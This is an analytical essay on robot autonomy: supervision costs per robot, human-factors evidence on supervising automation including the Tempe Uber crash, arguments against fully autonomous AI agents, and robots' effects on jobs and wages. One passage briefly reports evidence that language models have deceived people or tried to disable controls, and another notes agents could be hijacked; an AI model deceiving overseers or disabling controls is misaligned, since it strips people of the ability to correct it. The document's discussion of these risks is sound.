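When each robot has its own supervisor, the robots cost nearly three times as much as the workers. They break even when one supervisor manages four robots, which requires each robot to work unattended for nine minutes for every three minutes of attention. With so little margin, small failures matter. If a nervous supervisor manages only three robots, the cost rises to $30, and the employer would do better to keep the workers.

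Going from one robot per supervisor to ten saves $54 of the $60 that supervision adds to the cost. Going from ten to thirty saves another $4, and removing the last supervisor saves the remaining $2. That last step is probably the hardest for engineers, because the robot must then handle every rare problem it used to pass to a person. At thirty robots per supervisor, a robot that worked 20% faster would save the same $2 and could still call for help.

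Removing the supervisor could also slow the robot down. Crandall and colleagues depicted a fully autonomous robot, given the technology of 2005, as performing steadily but less well than it could with a person steering. In the example, full autonomy would cost more than it saved if losing the shared supervisor cut the robot's speed from 50% of a person's to below about 42%. On cost alone, an employer should often prefer a semi-autonomous robot that occasionally needs help.

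Olsen and Goodrich, who developed fan-out, similarly call robots that need no intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal", because people want effective servants. *Autonomy* likewise treats autonomy as useful only where it supports productive interaction between people and robots.

The formula also helps expose a misleading way to improve a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half its original speed, the break-even robot might run alone for 18 minutes instead of nine, and one person could supervise seven of them instead of four. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as needing less help, but it would produce only a quarter as much as a worker, and the cost of a human-equivalent hour would rise from $25 to about $37.

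### Makers' claims about hourly cost

Claims that robot labour is cheap usually concern the cost of the machine. Carlisle says that the equivalent hourly cost of robot labour has fallen steadily over 50 years while the cost of human labour has risen. That claim comes from the sellers' side of the market, but McKinsey's *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* gives it some support, reporting that the average price of a robot halved in real terms over 30 years and fell further relative to the cost of labour. The work a robot does can still cost much more than the machine itself. A maker could correctly quote $5 an hour for the example robot, but a buyer with ten robots per supervisor would pay $16 for the amount of work a person does in an hour.

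Cheaper hardware makes little difference while each robot needs its own supervisor. Sacra reports that Tesla has a target of 50,000 to 100,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2026, at less than $20,000 each. A $20,000 robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for three years would cost about $1.70 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it worked at half a person's speed and had a supervisor to itself, the work a person does in an hour would still cost about $63, compared with $70 for the machine that costs $5 an hour.

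Digit reportedly costs Schaeffler about as much as human labour. This figure is more informative than a target price because the robot is doing a real job, but neither Schaeffler nor the robot's maker has disclosed how many Digits are in use. Without that number and the hours people spend helping the robots, outsiders can't tell whether the figure would hold for a larger fleet. That also depends on how fast and reliably the robots work, which can't be established from makers' claims alone.

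An hourly figure can also leave out the cost of installation. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2015) describes robot cells, the fenced workstations in which most industrial robots operate, as so expensive to design and set up that they need long production runs to pay for themselves. Parsons and Kearsley estimated that installation could cost as much as the robot itself and that software could cost more than the hardware. Much of this is human labour done before the robot starts work. Olsen and Goodrich would count that labour as a form of interaction, because a robot that runs alone for hours after months of reprogramming has taken up a lot of somebody's attention. A robot that people can teach quickly may therefore save more labour over its life than one that runs longer without help, especially if its job changes every few weeks.

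### Why designers still want to remove the last supervisor

Companies' best reason for trying so hard to do without even the last supervisor, who costs little, is that supervisors are scarce. UBTECH's new factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If those robots worked around the clock with one supervisor for every ten, they would need 1,000 supervisors on duty at all times, or about 4,200 people working 40 hours a week. The fleet could grow only as fast as its owners could recruit and train supervisors, and the employers most interested in robots are often those who already have trouble hiring.

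Robots can ease a labour shortage without being fully autonomous. In the example, one supervisor oversees ten half-speed robots, which together do the work of five people. Even with three robots per supervisor, each person employed produces as much as one and a half workers. At that ratio the robots cost $30 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $25 for a worker, but an employer who can't find a worker at any acceptable wage might still buy them. This may be part of the reason Japanese manufacturers invested before the returns were clear. The argument for eliminating supervisors entirely is strongest for a company that wants to put out robots by the hundred thousand.

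Competition gives designers another reason to pursue autonomy. In the example, a company with no supervisors pays $10 where its rival pays $12, a sixth less. If both sell a service that is mostly robot labour, the first company can undercut the second and still make a profit. With one supervisor for every thirty robots, supervision adds $1 to each hour that a robot runs, so a fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 8,000 hours a year, would cost $8 million a year to supervise.

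The argument for full autonomy gets stronger as machines get cheaper. If the machine costs $1.70 an hour instead of $5, a human-equivalent hour costs $5.40 with one supervisor for every thirty robots and $3.40 with no supervisor. Supervision still adds only $2, but that is now more than a third of the total. A company that expects hardware prices to keep falling therefore has a reason to work on full autonomy before the savings justify the expense.

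The reply is weak because it leaves out the losses a supervisor can prevent. A person who watches thirty robots may notice when one of them is about to damage stock or injure somebody. At $1 per robot-hour, supervision covers its cost if it prevents one $10,000 loss in every 10,000 robot-hours. A company that pays for its accidents has to count those losses. If other people bear them, removing the supervisor may be profitable for the company even when everyone together would be better off with one.

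## The case for keeping people in control of robots

Some engineers and psychologists want people to keep control of robots even when a company could afford full autonomy. Most of their evidence comes from industrial plants, cockpits and cars, where people have supervised automatic equipment for decades. But the same evidence suggests that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, which is the best objection to their view.

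### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating part of a job can make the rest harder for the person who does it. Bainbridge described a designer who considers the operator unreliable, automates as much as possible, and leaves the operator the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The machine therefore does the easy, routine work, and the person waits for the cases it can't handle.

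While they wait, operators get worse at handling those cases. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never get that practice.

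The operator also has to take over when something has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual. Operators who controlled a process manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds doesn't have time to do this.

Asking people to watch more carefully would not help much. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article that revisits Bainbridge's paper, adds that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for.

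Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator, but did not conclude that factories should return to manual control. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the equipment should shut itself down. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process at all.

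The supervisor of a fleet of warehouse carriers has an easier job than Bainbridge's operator in one respect. A carrier that can't identify an object stops and sends a request for help, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch a screen to spot the problem. If one person supervises thirty carriers, the requests may also be frequent enough to keep that person in practice. As the carriers improve, though, the requests become rarer and probably stranger. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. That training need not cost much for a large fleet. If a supervisor who earns $30 an hour and oversees thirty carriers spends a tenth of the time practising, the cost of supervision rises from $1 to about $1.11 per carrier-hour.

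### Why more automation need not mean less control

David Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, argues more broadly in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that working robots always operate within human organisations. His examples include undersea vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft. An undersea robot may spend hours out of contact, but people wrote its software, chose where it would dive and will interpret its data. Mindell therefore asks where the people are and when they act, rather than whether a machine no longer needs them.

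Mindell's description is right, but it doesn't settle how much control anyone has at a given moment. A driverless taxi fits the description because it has programmers, mechanics and remote staff, but a pedestrian who steps in front of it still depends on the software to brake in time.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) object to how engineers plan for autonomy. They reject the ideas that autonomy is a single quantity, that engineers can plan soundly around a scale of levels, and that autonomy is a component they can simply add. They also deny that "autonomous systems" are truly autonomous, that full autonomy would end the need for collaboration, that machines simply substitute for people or multiply what people can do, and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable.

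The point about collaboration matters most for robot design. A robot that can search a collapsed building by itself still has to report what it finds in a form the rescue crew can use, and the crew needs a way to tell it that a wall is about to fall. Designers who work only on reducing interventions may neglect both.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a machine can combine high automation with high human control. Sheridan's ten-level scale puts the two at opposite ends of one line, so more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman instead gives each its own axis. A phone camera is high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure while its user frames the picture and decides when to take it. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the passenger almost no control, which is appropriate because nobody could react fast enough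 to deploy it.

The camera works because the machine and the person control different things. If both tried to set the exposure at once, one would have to be able to overrule the other. Similarly, the manager of a warehouse carrier can keep tight control of speed limits and forbidden areas while the carrier does all the driving, but the manager and the software can't both have final control of the brakes. Shneiderman's argument is therefore a good reason to divide decisions carefully, but it doesn't show that a person can supervise every decision a fast machine makes.

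Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, tested a similar idea by asking 21 people about household robots. They saw a video of a real robot and read descriptions of four ways to run it. The robot could act autonomously, learn from the user's demonstrations, be steered by a remote professional, or be steered by the user. Participants rated how much control they would feel they had, from one to five.

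The researchers' statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 for the robot the user steers, 2.5 for the one the user teaches and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. It predicts about 1.4 for the robot steered by a stranger, no better than full autonomy. People seemed to care more about being in control themselves than about having a human in control. For a low-risk job like watering plants, they were happy with a robot that acted alone. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

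Yang and colleagues conclude that letting users program a robot can preserve their sense of control. Their design can't quite show this, because they also told participants that a user could take over the learning robot with a controller. They offered no such option for the autonomous robot and said that it might start chores without a command. The participants were also mostly young women at one American university, and none of them used the robots. The study is better evidence of what people want than of whether their control would make a robot safer. For example, a parent who insists on steering a robot as it makes a snack could still overlook the peanuts.

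### How well people supervise

To find out how people cope when automation fails, researchers in 2014 pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much was automated and by how well people performed. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which would be +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse.

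| Situation | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Automation working normally | +0.51 | 16 |
| Person takes over after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |

More automation generally improved routine work and made recovery worse. Both effects were stronger in experiments that compared systems that only supply or analyse information with systems that also help choose the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. This fits Bainbridge's account, since people who no longer make the decisions get less practice at making them. But the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because the individual results imply that it depends on only two experiments. Rankings also don't measure how much worse people became, and most of the experiments used students.

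Several of the 18 studies involved robots or drones. In one, *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm. With more automation, people did the routine task better and felt less burdened, but they were less aware of the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what will happen in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off and argues that refining the model can address some criticisms of it. The effect plausibly runs in the same direction for robots because its causes are so ordinary, but an employer would have to measure its size with trained staff and the actual machines.

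Studies of partially automated cars, in which the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over, give a better idea of how well people pay attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators. On average, drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without the automation, but with it on they were more likely to look away from the road and do other things.

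Some of the studies suggest that drivers supervise automation less well over time. In an hour-long simulator experiment, drivers using automation reacted no more slowly overall, but their reactions slowed after 40 minutes, close to the half-hour limit Bainbridge cited. In two of the road studies, drivers who had used such systems before gave more attention to other tasks when the automation was on. A short trial with new users could therefore make supervision look more reliable than it will be a few months later.

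A driver who looks away does not always crash, and an automated car may avoid some accidents that its driver would have caused. But *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who do other tasks are less aware of the situation with automation than when driving manually. If the software then makes a mistake, they have to work out what is happening before they can correct it.

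### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

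The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. When it finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the system's audible warning came only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

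Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention for the crash, but it also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Both criticisms are fair, because the operator neglected a clear duty and Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

The crash supports keeping a person in control, since an attentive operator could probably have saved Herzberg's life. But it also shows the risk of relying on that person. Because an operator was present, Uber could count on her to brake in an emergency and leave the automatic emergency brake switched off.

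### The 2025 arguments against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people increase as they hand over more control. The paper is mainly about software agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. It ranks them on five levels of autonomy and calls only the highest "fully autonomous". An agent at that level writes and runs new code without limits set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in reaching it and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

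A warehouse carrier that ran for years without help would not be fully autonomous in this sense if it only followed software that engineers had written. A ban based on the definition would therefore allow a warehouse with no supervisors, but it would prohibit a robot that could rewrite its own control program, even if someone watched it all day.

Some of the reasoning behind the ban applies to robots anyway. Mitchell and colleagues warn that individually safe actions can combine to cause harm, and that an attacker could hijack an agent. A hijacked carrier could injure someone, which a hijacked email program could not do directly. But engineers can also limit a robot physically. A weak motor or a fence reduces the harm it can do, whatever its software does, and software agents have no exact equivalent.

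The claim that risk rises with autonomy is also less certain for robots. Mitchell and colleagues base it on research papers, product descriptions and their own analysis, not on accident rates at different levels of autonomy. They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a strong argument for human judgement when people have time to check and a mistake would be catastrophic, but it is little help in deciding whether a person or the robot should control the brakes when a child runs in front of a delivery robot.

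Adewumi and colleagues use "fully autonomous" to mean AI that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They base their argument partly on evidence that language models have deceived people or tried to disable controls. That evidence is relevant to a robot if a similar model chooses its actions, and engineers are already building such robots. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use large language models, but describes the research as largely exploratory.

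Weapons are a harder case, because an armed robot could be dangerous without ever choosing its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues say it would be dangerous if it merely adapted to its surroundings without responsible human oversight. They cite an open letter, signed by more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers, that calls for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. Many people think a human being should be responsible for a decision to kill, and this argument for human control applies even if the machine would make no more mistakes than a soldier.

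Adewumi and colleagues' argument about trust is less convincing. They point out that people tend to accept the decisions of AI systems without checking them, and conclude that a person should oversee these systems. But the overseer may trust the system for the same reasons. Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to work out the right form of oversight for each use. This is reasonable, since a surgical robot and a vacuum cleaner need different arrangements, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

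### Google's reply

Google's car project also found that people supervise automation poorly, but it concluded that cars should drive without their help. In 2013 it let employees test a system that drove on motorways while they supervised. John Krafcik, who later ran the project when it was a company called Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras in the cars had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at high speed. Google dropped the system and concentrated on cars that would never need a passenger to take over. In 2014 it showed a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

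The reasoning is that a bored supervisor can be worse than none, because designers and managers may take more risks when they believe somebody will catch the mistakes. Suppose the presence of a supervisor leads a company to accept *r* times as many dangerous errors from the machine, and the supervisor catches a fraction *c* of them. Compared with a machine that works alone, the number of accidents changes by a factor of

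*r* × (1 − *c*)

If the company accepts 50% more errors, *r* is 1.5. An attentive supervisor who catches 90% of them cuts accidents by 85%. A distracted one who catches 20% leaves the company with 20% more accidents than it would have had with no supervisor. The supervisor has to catch more than a third of the errors to reduce accidents at all. These numbers are invented, but Tempe shows how a company can accept more errors while its supervisor is distracted.

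The reply assumes that the company will make the machine safer before it removes the supervising driver. If the company removes the driver and leaves the software unchanged, *r* stays at 1.5 and *c* falls to zero, so accidents increase. Removing the driver is safer only if it forces the company to build a machine that can handle emergencies or stop safely by itself, and somebody checks that the company has done so.

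### When a person helps

Google was right about emergencies that leave only seconds to react, because it's unreasonable to expect someone to sit still for hours and then immediately correct a machine that almost never goes wrong. Bainbridge would probably agree, having called for automatic responses to very fast failures. Critics of full autonomy are right that people should still decide what the machine is for and where it may operate, and should be able to withdraw it. These decisions don't require anyone to watch the machine constantly.

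| What the person does | Time available | If the person isn't paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the task and its limits | Hours or days | A colleague can check before work starts |
| Answers a robot that has stopped safely | Minutes | The robot loses working time |
| Corrects a dangerous movement | Seconds | Somebody may be hurt |

Supervision works best when the person has enough to do. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested supervision in a simulated search for resources on the Moon, with one operator and five robots. The robots generated and shared out much of the work, but the operator could change their priorities or take over. Although one robot failed completely, the team finished 82.3% of its tasks. The researchers report that the system ran with 86% autonomy and an operator workload of 78.2%, which they consider limited. With that workload, the operator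 was unlikely to get bored but might have struggled if several robots had needed help at once.

The hardest cases are machines that can't stop and wait for help. A robot carrying goods can wait in an aisle for ten minutes, but a drone has to keep flying or find somewhere to land, and a surgical robot can't stop halfway through an operation. A company that builds such a machine has to pay for reliable automatic recovery, for people who practise taking over, or for both. Keeping a person nearby mainly gives the company someone to blame if it can't show that at least one of these works.

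## The case that workers lose income and bargaining power

Advocates for workers worry most about robots that work well, because a carrier robot that needs help every ten minutes still gives somebody a job, while one that runs all year without help may not. These advocates fear that robots will lower what people can earn and leave workers with little to bargain with once an employer can operate without them.

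### Competing with a machine that draws no wage

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". A slave owner pays only for upkeep, so free workers who compete for the same job have to accept a wage close to that cost. A robot that does an hour of human work for $10 can limit wages in the same way, because people who offer nothing better can't keep charging $25.

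Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He didn't expect business to prevent this, because an industrialist could make a quick profit from the new machines and get out before the crash. The year before the book appeared, he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he worried that if he stayed out of the field, his ideas would pass to people less friendly to organised labour. He had thought of giving the ideas to a company with a decent labour policy, but knew of none that was both honest enough and secure enough to keep control of them.

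In an earlier passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener called "competition" the key word in his argument and allowed that mechanical labour might be good for humanity. Workers who have to sell the same labour as a machine are in trouble unless they can find work that machines do badly or not at all. His reasoning is sound for workers who can't find such work, but the forecast required most workers to be in that position, and so far they haven't been.

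### Taking the program away from the machinist

Automation can also reduce the bargaining power of workers who keep their jobs. After the Second World War, engineers had several ways to make a machine tool, such as a lathe, run automatically. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers for the machine. Record-playback still depended on the machinist's skill, while numerical control let a company move much of the skilled work to an office, where managers could supervise it more closely.

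The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production*, argues that managers and the US Air Force chose numerical control, which became the industry standard, over equally promising methods because those methods left control of production with skilled workers. He supports this with a history of a large General Electric plant in Massachusetts. If he is right, machinists lost power because of a choice managers made, and other kinds of automatic machines could have left them with more.

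A specialist in numerical control objected, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, that the argument doesn't work for the machine tool industry. There is also a technical explanation, which is that record-playback had shortcomings at first and could copy only what somebody could already make by hand. The reference publisher EBSCO says numerical control succeeded both because it could automate general-purpose machine tools and because it gave managers more control. Both reasons probably mattered, but they are hard to separate because a manager who wanted cheaper parts would often have bought the same machine as one who wanted to weaken the machinists.

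### When cheaper production brings jobs back

Robots can also create demand for labour. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes production as a set of tasks, each of which a company gives to people or to machines. In their model, automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. It also has a productivity effect, because production gets cheaper, customers buy more, and companies need more people for the tasks they haven't automated.

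Suppose a company employs 100 people, and 20 of them do a task that accounts for 20% of its costs. Robots take over the whole task. The other 80 people still produce as much per hour and earn the same wages. Competition forces the company to pass on every saving, so its price always equals its cost. Demand has an elasticity of 1.5, which means that a 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1.5%. If the robots save a fraction *s* of what the task used to cost,

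jobs left = 80 / (1 − 0.2 × *s*)^1.5

| Saving on the task | Change in price | Change in sales | Jobs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.8% | +1.2% | 81 |
| 60% | −12% | +21% | 97 |
| 69% | −14% | +25% | 100 |
| 100% | −20% | +40% | 112 |

A robot that is barely worth buying destroys the most jobs. It replaces the same 20 people as a much better robot, but it hardly lowers the price of what they made, so customers buy little more of it. An employer who replaces a $25 worker with an unsupervised robot that does the same work for $10 saves 60%. If the robot costs $24, the employer saves only 4%. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that automation is most likely to reduce the demand for labour when wages were already low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers.

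The example leaves out the people who build, repair and supervise the robots, so it exaggerates the job losses when a robot needs so much supervision that it saves little. But it is optimistic in assuming that customers get all the savings. If the company had no serious competitors and kept the savings as profit, sales would stay the same and only 80 jobs would remain, however good the robots were.

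The number of jobs left also depends on the elasticity. If it were 0.5 instead of 1.5, a 60% saving would leave 85 jobs. Customers would spend about 6% less on the product in total, and spending that money elsewhere could create jobs in other industries. At 1.5, they spend about 7% more on the product, so the company saves some of its own jobs by taking sales from other businesses.

People can also find work in tasks that didn't exist before, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. This gives good reason to doubt forecasts that only count the jobs machines could do. But they estimate that over the last three decades of their data, displacement was stronger and the creation of new tasks considerably weaker than in the decades before. Although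 reinstatement has happened often, it may not keep pace with displacement.

### Jobs and wages where robots arrived

The broadest evidence that robots raise output comes from Graetz and Michaels (2018), who studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 in *Robots at Work*. Industries that are doing well may buy more robots, so a simple comparison could overstate how much growth the robots caused. To reduce this problem, they used differences in how well robots suit each industry's tasks, which make some industries more likely to adopt robots for technical reasons. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% to productivity over the whole period. They also found that output prices fell and that total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of employment did fall.

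Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found larger losses when they compared local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They couldn't simply count the robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure to them. Exposure was high if, before the main advances in robotics, many people in the area worked in industries that later adopted robots quickly. They measured how quickly industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States, so that problems specific to American factories would not distort the result.

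Over this period the United States gained roughly one robot for every thousand workers. In an area with that increase, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services, since people who lose factory wages spend less nearby.

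The national loss was smaller because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods and from the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at about 3.3 jobs per robot, with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people employed and 0.42% in wages. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of how areas trade. They needed the model because comparing areas can't reveal an effect that all of them share.

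The local result passed some demanding checks. The areas most exposed to robots had not already been declining between 1970 and 1990, the car industry alone didn't account for the effect, and investment in other machinery and computers didn't produce similar losses. A shock that hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States could still have biased the result. Even if the national estimate is right, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot at one robot per thousand workers means about one worker in 300 lost a job over those years. This was serious for some factory towns but far less severe than the depression Wiener expected.

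Other countries have had different results. German factories lost about two jobs for every robot they added, but new service jobs made up for the loss in the areas affected, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). It adds that stable employment can hide the fact that an occupation is no longer open to the next generation. A town may have as many jobs as before, but a school-leaver who would once have become a welder may take lower-paid warehouse work instead.

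*Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) found that robot adoption in Viet Nam between 2014 and 2020 raised both employment and wages in the more exposed districts. One possible reason is that Vietnamese factories sell much of their output abroad. If robots help them take orders away from factories in other countries, some of the job losses will happen in those countries and won't appear in Vietnamese data.

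### Why a company can hire while its industry shrinks

Robots can reduce employment across an industry even though the companies that buy them often hire more people. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes research on French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Hours worked rose by 10.9% at companies that adopted robots, but a 20 percentage point rise in robot use reduced employment across the industry by 3.2%. Acemoglu, who worked on the study, explained that companies whose costs fall expand at the expense of competitors whose costs stay the same.

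An example with two invented companies shows how both figures can be right. Each starts with 100 workers and sells 100 machines a week. One buys robots, needs 10% fewer workers per machine and cuts its price. Its sales rise to 123 machines a week, so it employs 111 people. The other company's sales drop to 83, and it keeps 83 workers. Together they now sell 206 machines instead of 200, with 194 workers instead of 200. Employment has risen 11% at the company with robots but fallen 3% across the industry.

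Comparing the two companies would make robots look like job creators, because the damage to the second company would count as evidence in favour of the first. A regional study includes both companies if they are in the same area, along with the shop that loses customers when the second company lays people off and the care home that hires some of the laid-off workers. The regional result can therefore be better or worse than the industry's, depending on how quickly other employers expand.

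Growing demand can also hide robots' negative effect on employment. A company with many orders may buy robots and hire people in the same year, even if the robots reduce the number of people it needs to hire. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* uses French data from 1994 to 2013 to separate the effects of demand and automation. It finds that growing demand raised both robot imports and employment, but exposure to automation that did not result from demand led to job losses.

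*The Impact of Robots* (2026), a position paper from the robot industry's International Federation of Robotics, claims that industrial robots have increased the demand for labour and raised wages "in key sectors". That may be true of those sectors, but workers at competing firms or in the next town could still be worse off, which weakens the paper's reassurance.

The research doesn't support a single figure for jobs lost per robot. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a study of Portuguese companies, describes economists as "far from a consensus" at every level, from the industry to the individual worker. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that much of the harm falls on people in routine production jobs. Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, examined 18 industries in 32 European countries and found that more robots were associated with fewer routine jobs, though this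 doesn't establish that the robots were the cause. Barth (2026), using registers that match workers to their employers, found that when a company introduced robots, the wages of its skilled blue-collar workers with vocational qualifications fell, while those of its other workers hardly changed.

### Well-paid jobs are the most tempting to automate

A worker may earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a union negotiated the wage or the employer pays extra to keep staff. Economists call the difference a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that employers have most to gain from automating the jobs with the largest rents. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than what those workers could earn elsewhere.

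Engelberger's $55,000 robot paid for itself in 2.62 years by replacing an operator who earned $24,000 a year. Suppose that wage was 35% above what the operator could earn elsewhere. At the outside wage of about $17,800, the robot would have taken 3.7 years to pay for itself, and accountants who wanted their money back within three years would have rejected it. The extra $6,200 a year would then be the only reason the robot was worth buying, and the operator would lose it by moving to another job.

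Part of the employer's saving is therefore a loss to the worker rather than a gain in efficiency. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised American productivity by 3% over the whole period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90% of that gain. They also attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers since 1980 to automation, with lost rents accounting for about a fifth of that share. These results come from a working paper, depend on an economic model, and cover software and other machinery as well as robots. But several ways of estimating rents, including one based on how rarely people quit a job, gave results in the same direction.

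This offers a version of Noble's claim that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. A manager with no wish to weaken a union would still automate its members' jobs first if their wages made robots profitable. Each raise a union wins therefore makes robots a better investment, and so does a higher legal minimum wage. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, compared similar American companies on either side of state borders and found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average. If 5 plants in 100 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 5.4 would do so with the higher minimum wage.

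Future robots may threaten different people. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations' exposure to robotics in standard deviations from the average. The lowest-paid group scores +0.23 and the highest-paid −0.65. The gap is wider for education, from +0.85 for jobs that require the least to −1.22 for those that require the most. Employers won't necessarily buy robots for exposed jobs, and low wages make buying them less attractive. But if robots become just cheap enough to replace poorly paid workers, the savings will be small, and the productivity effect will restore few jobs.

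All the estimates of job losses come from a period when most robots were fixed arms doing repetitive factory work. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* warns against applying the American figures mechanically to other countries or to humanoid robots. Workers displaced from a car plant could look for jobs in warehouses, shops or care homes. Robots that could move between workplaces as easily as those workers do would leave them fewer jobs to move to, bringing them closer to the position Wiener described.

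### If governments no longer need workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from employers to governments. They claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour. A company that needs workers has to pay them and can lose money in a strike. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run it, and soldiers and police to enforce its orders. This dependence has given governments a practical reason to educate people and extend political rights. It also limits what even a dictator can do, because the police may refuse to fire on a crowd.

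Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government could be in a similar position if machines produced most of its country's wealth, and it would have less to fear from a revolt if machines also did the work of the police and the army. This could happen without any robot disobeying anyone. Companies and governments would hand over one job at a time because the machines were cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind their competitors.

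The argument covers AI in general, and much of it concerns office work and decision-making. Robots matter to it because software alone can't deliver food, repair a power line or guard a palace. As long as those jobs need people, the workers can refuse to do them, even if every clerk has been replaced. Autonomy matters too, because a government whose patrol robots need thousands of remote operators still needs those operators to cooperate.

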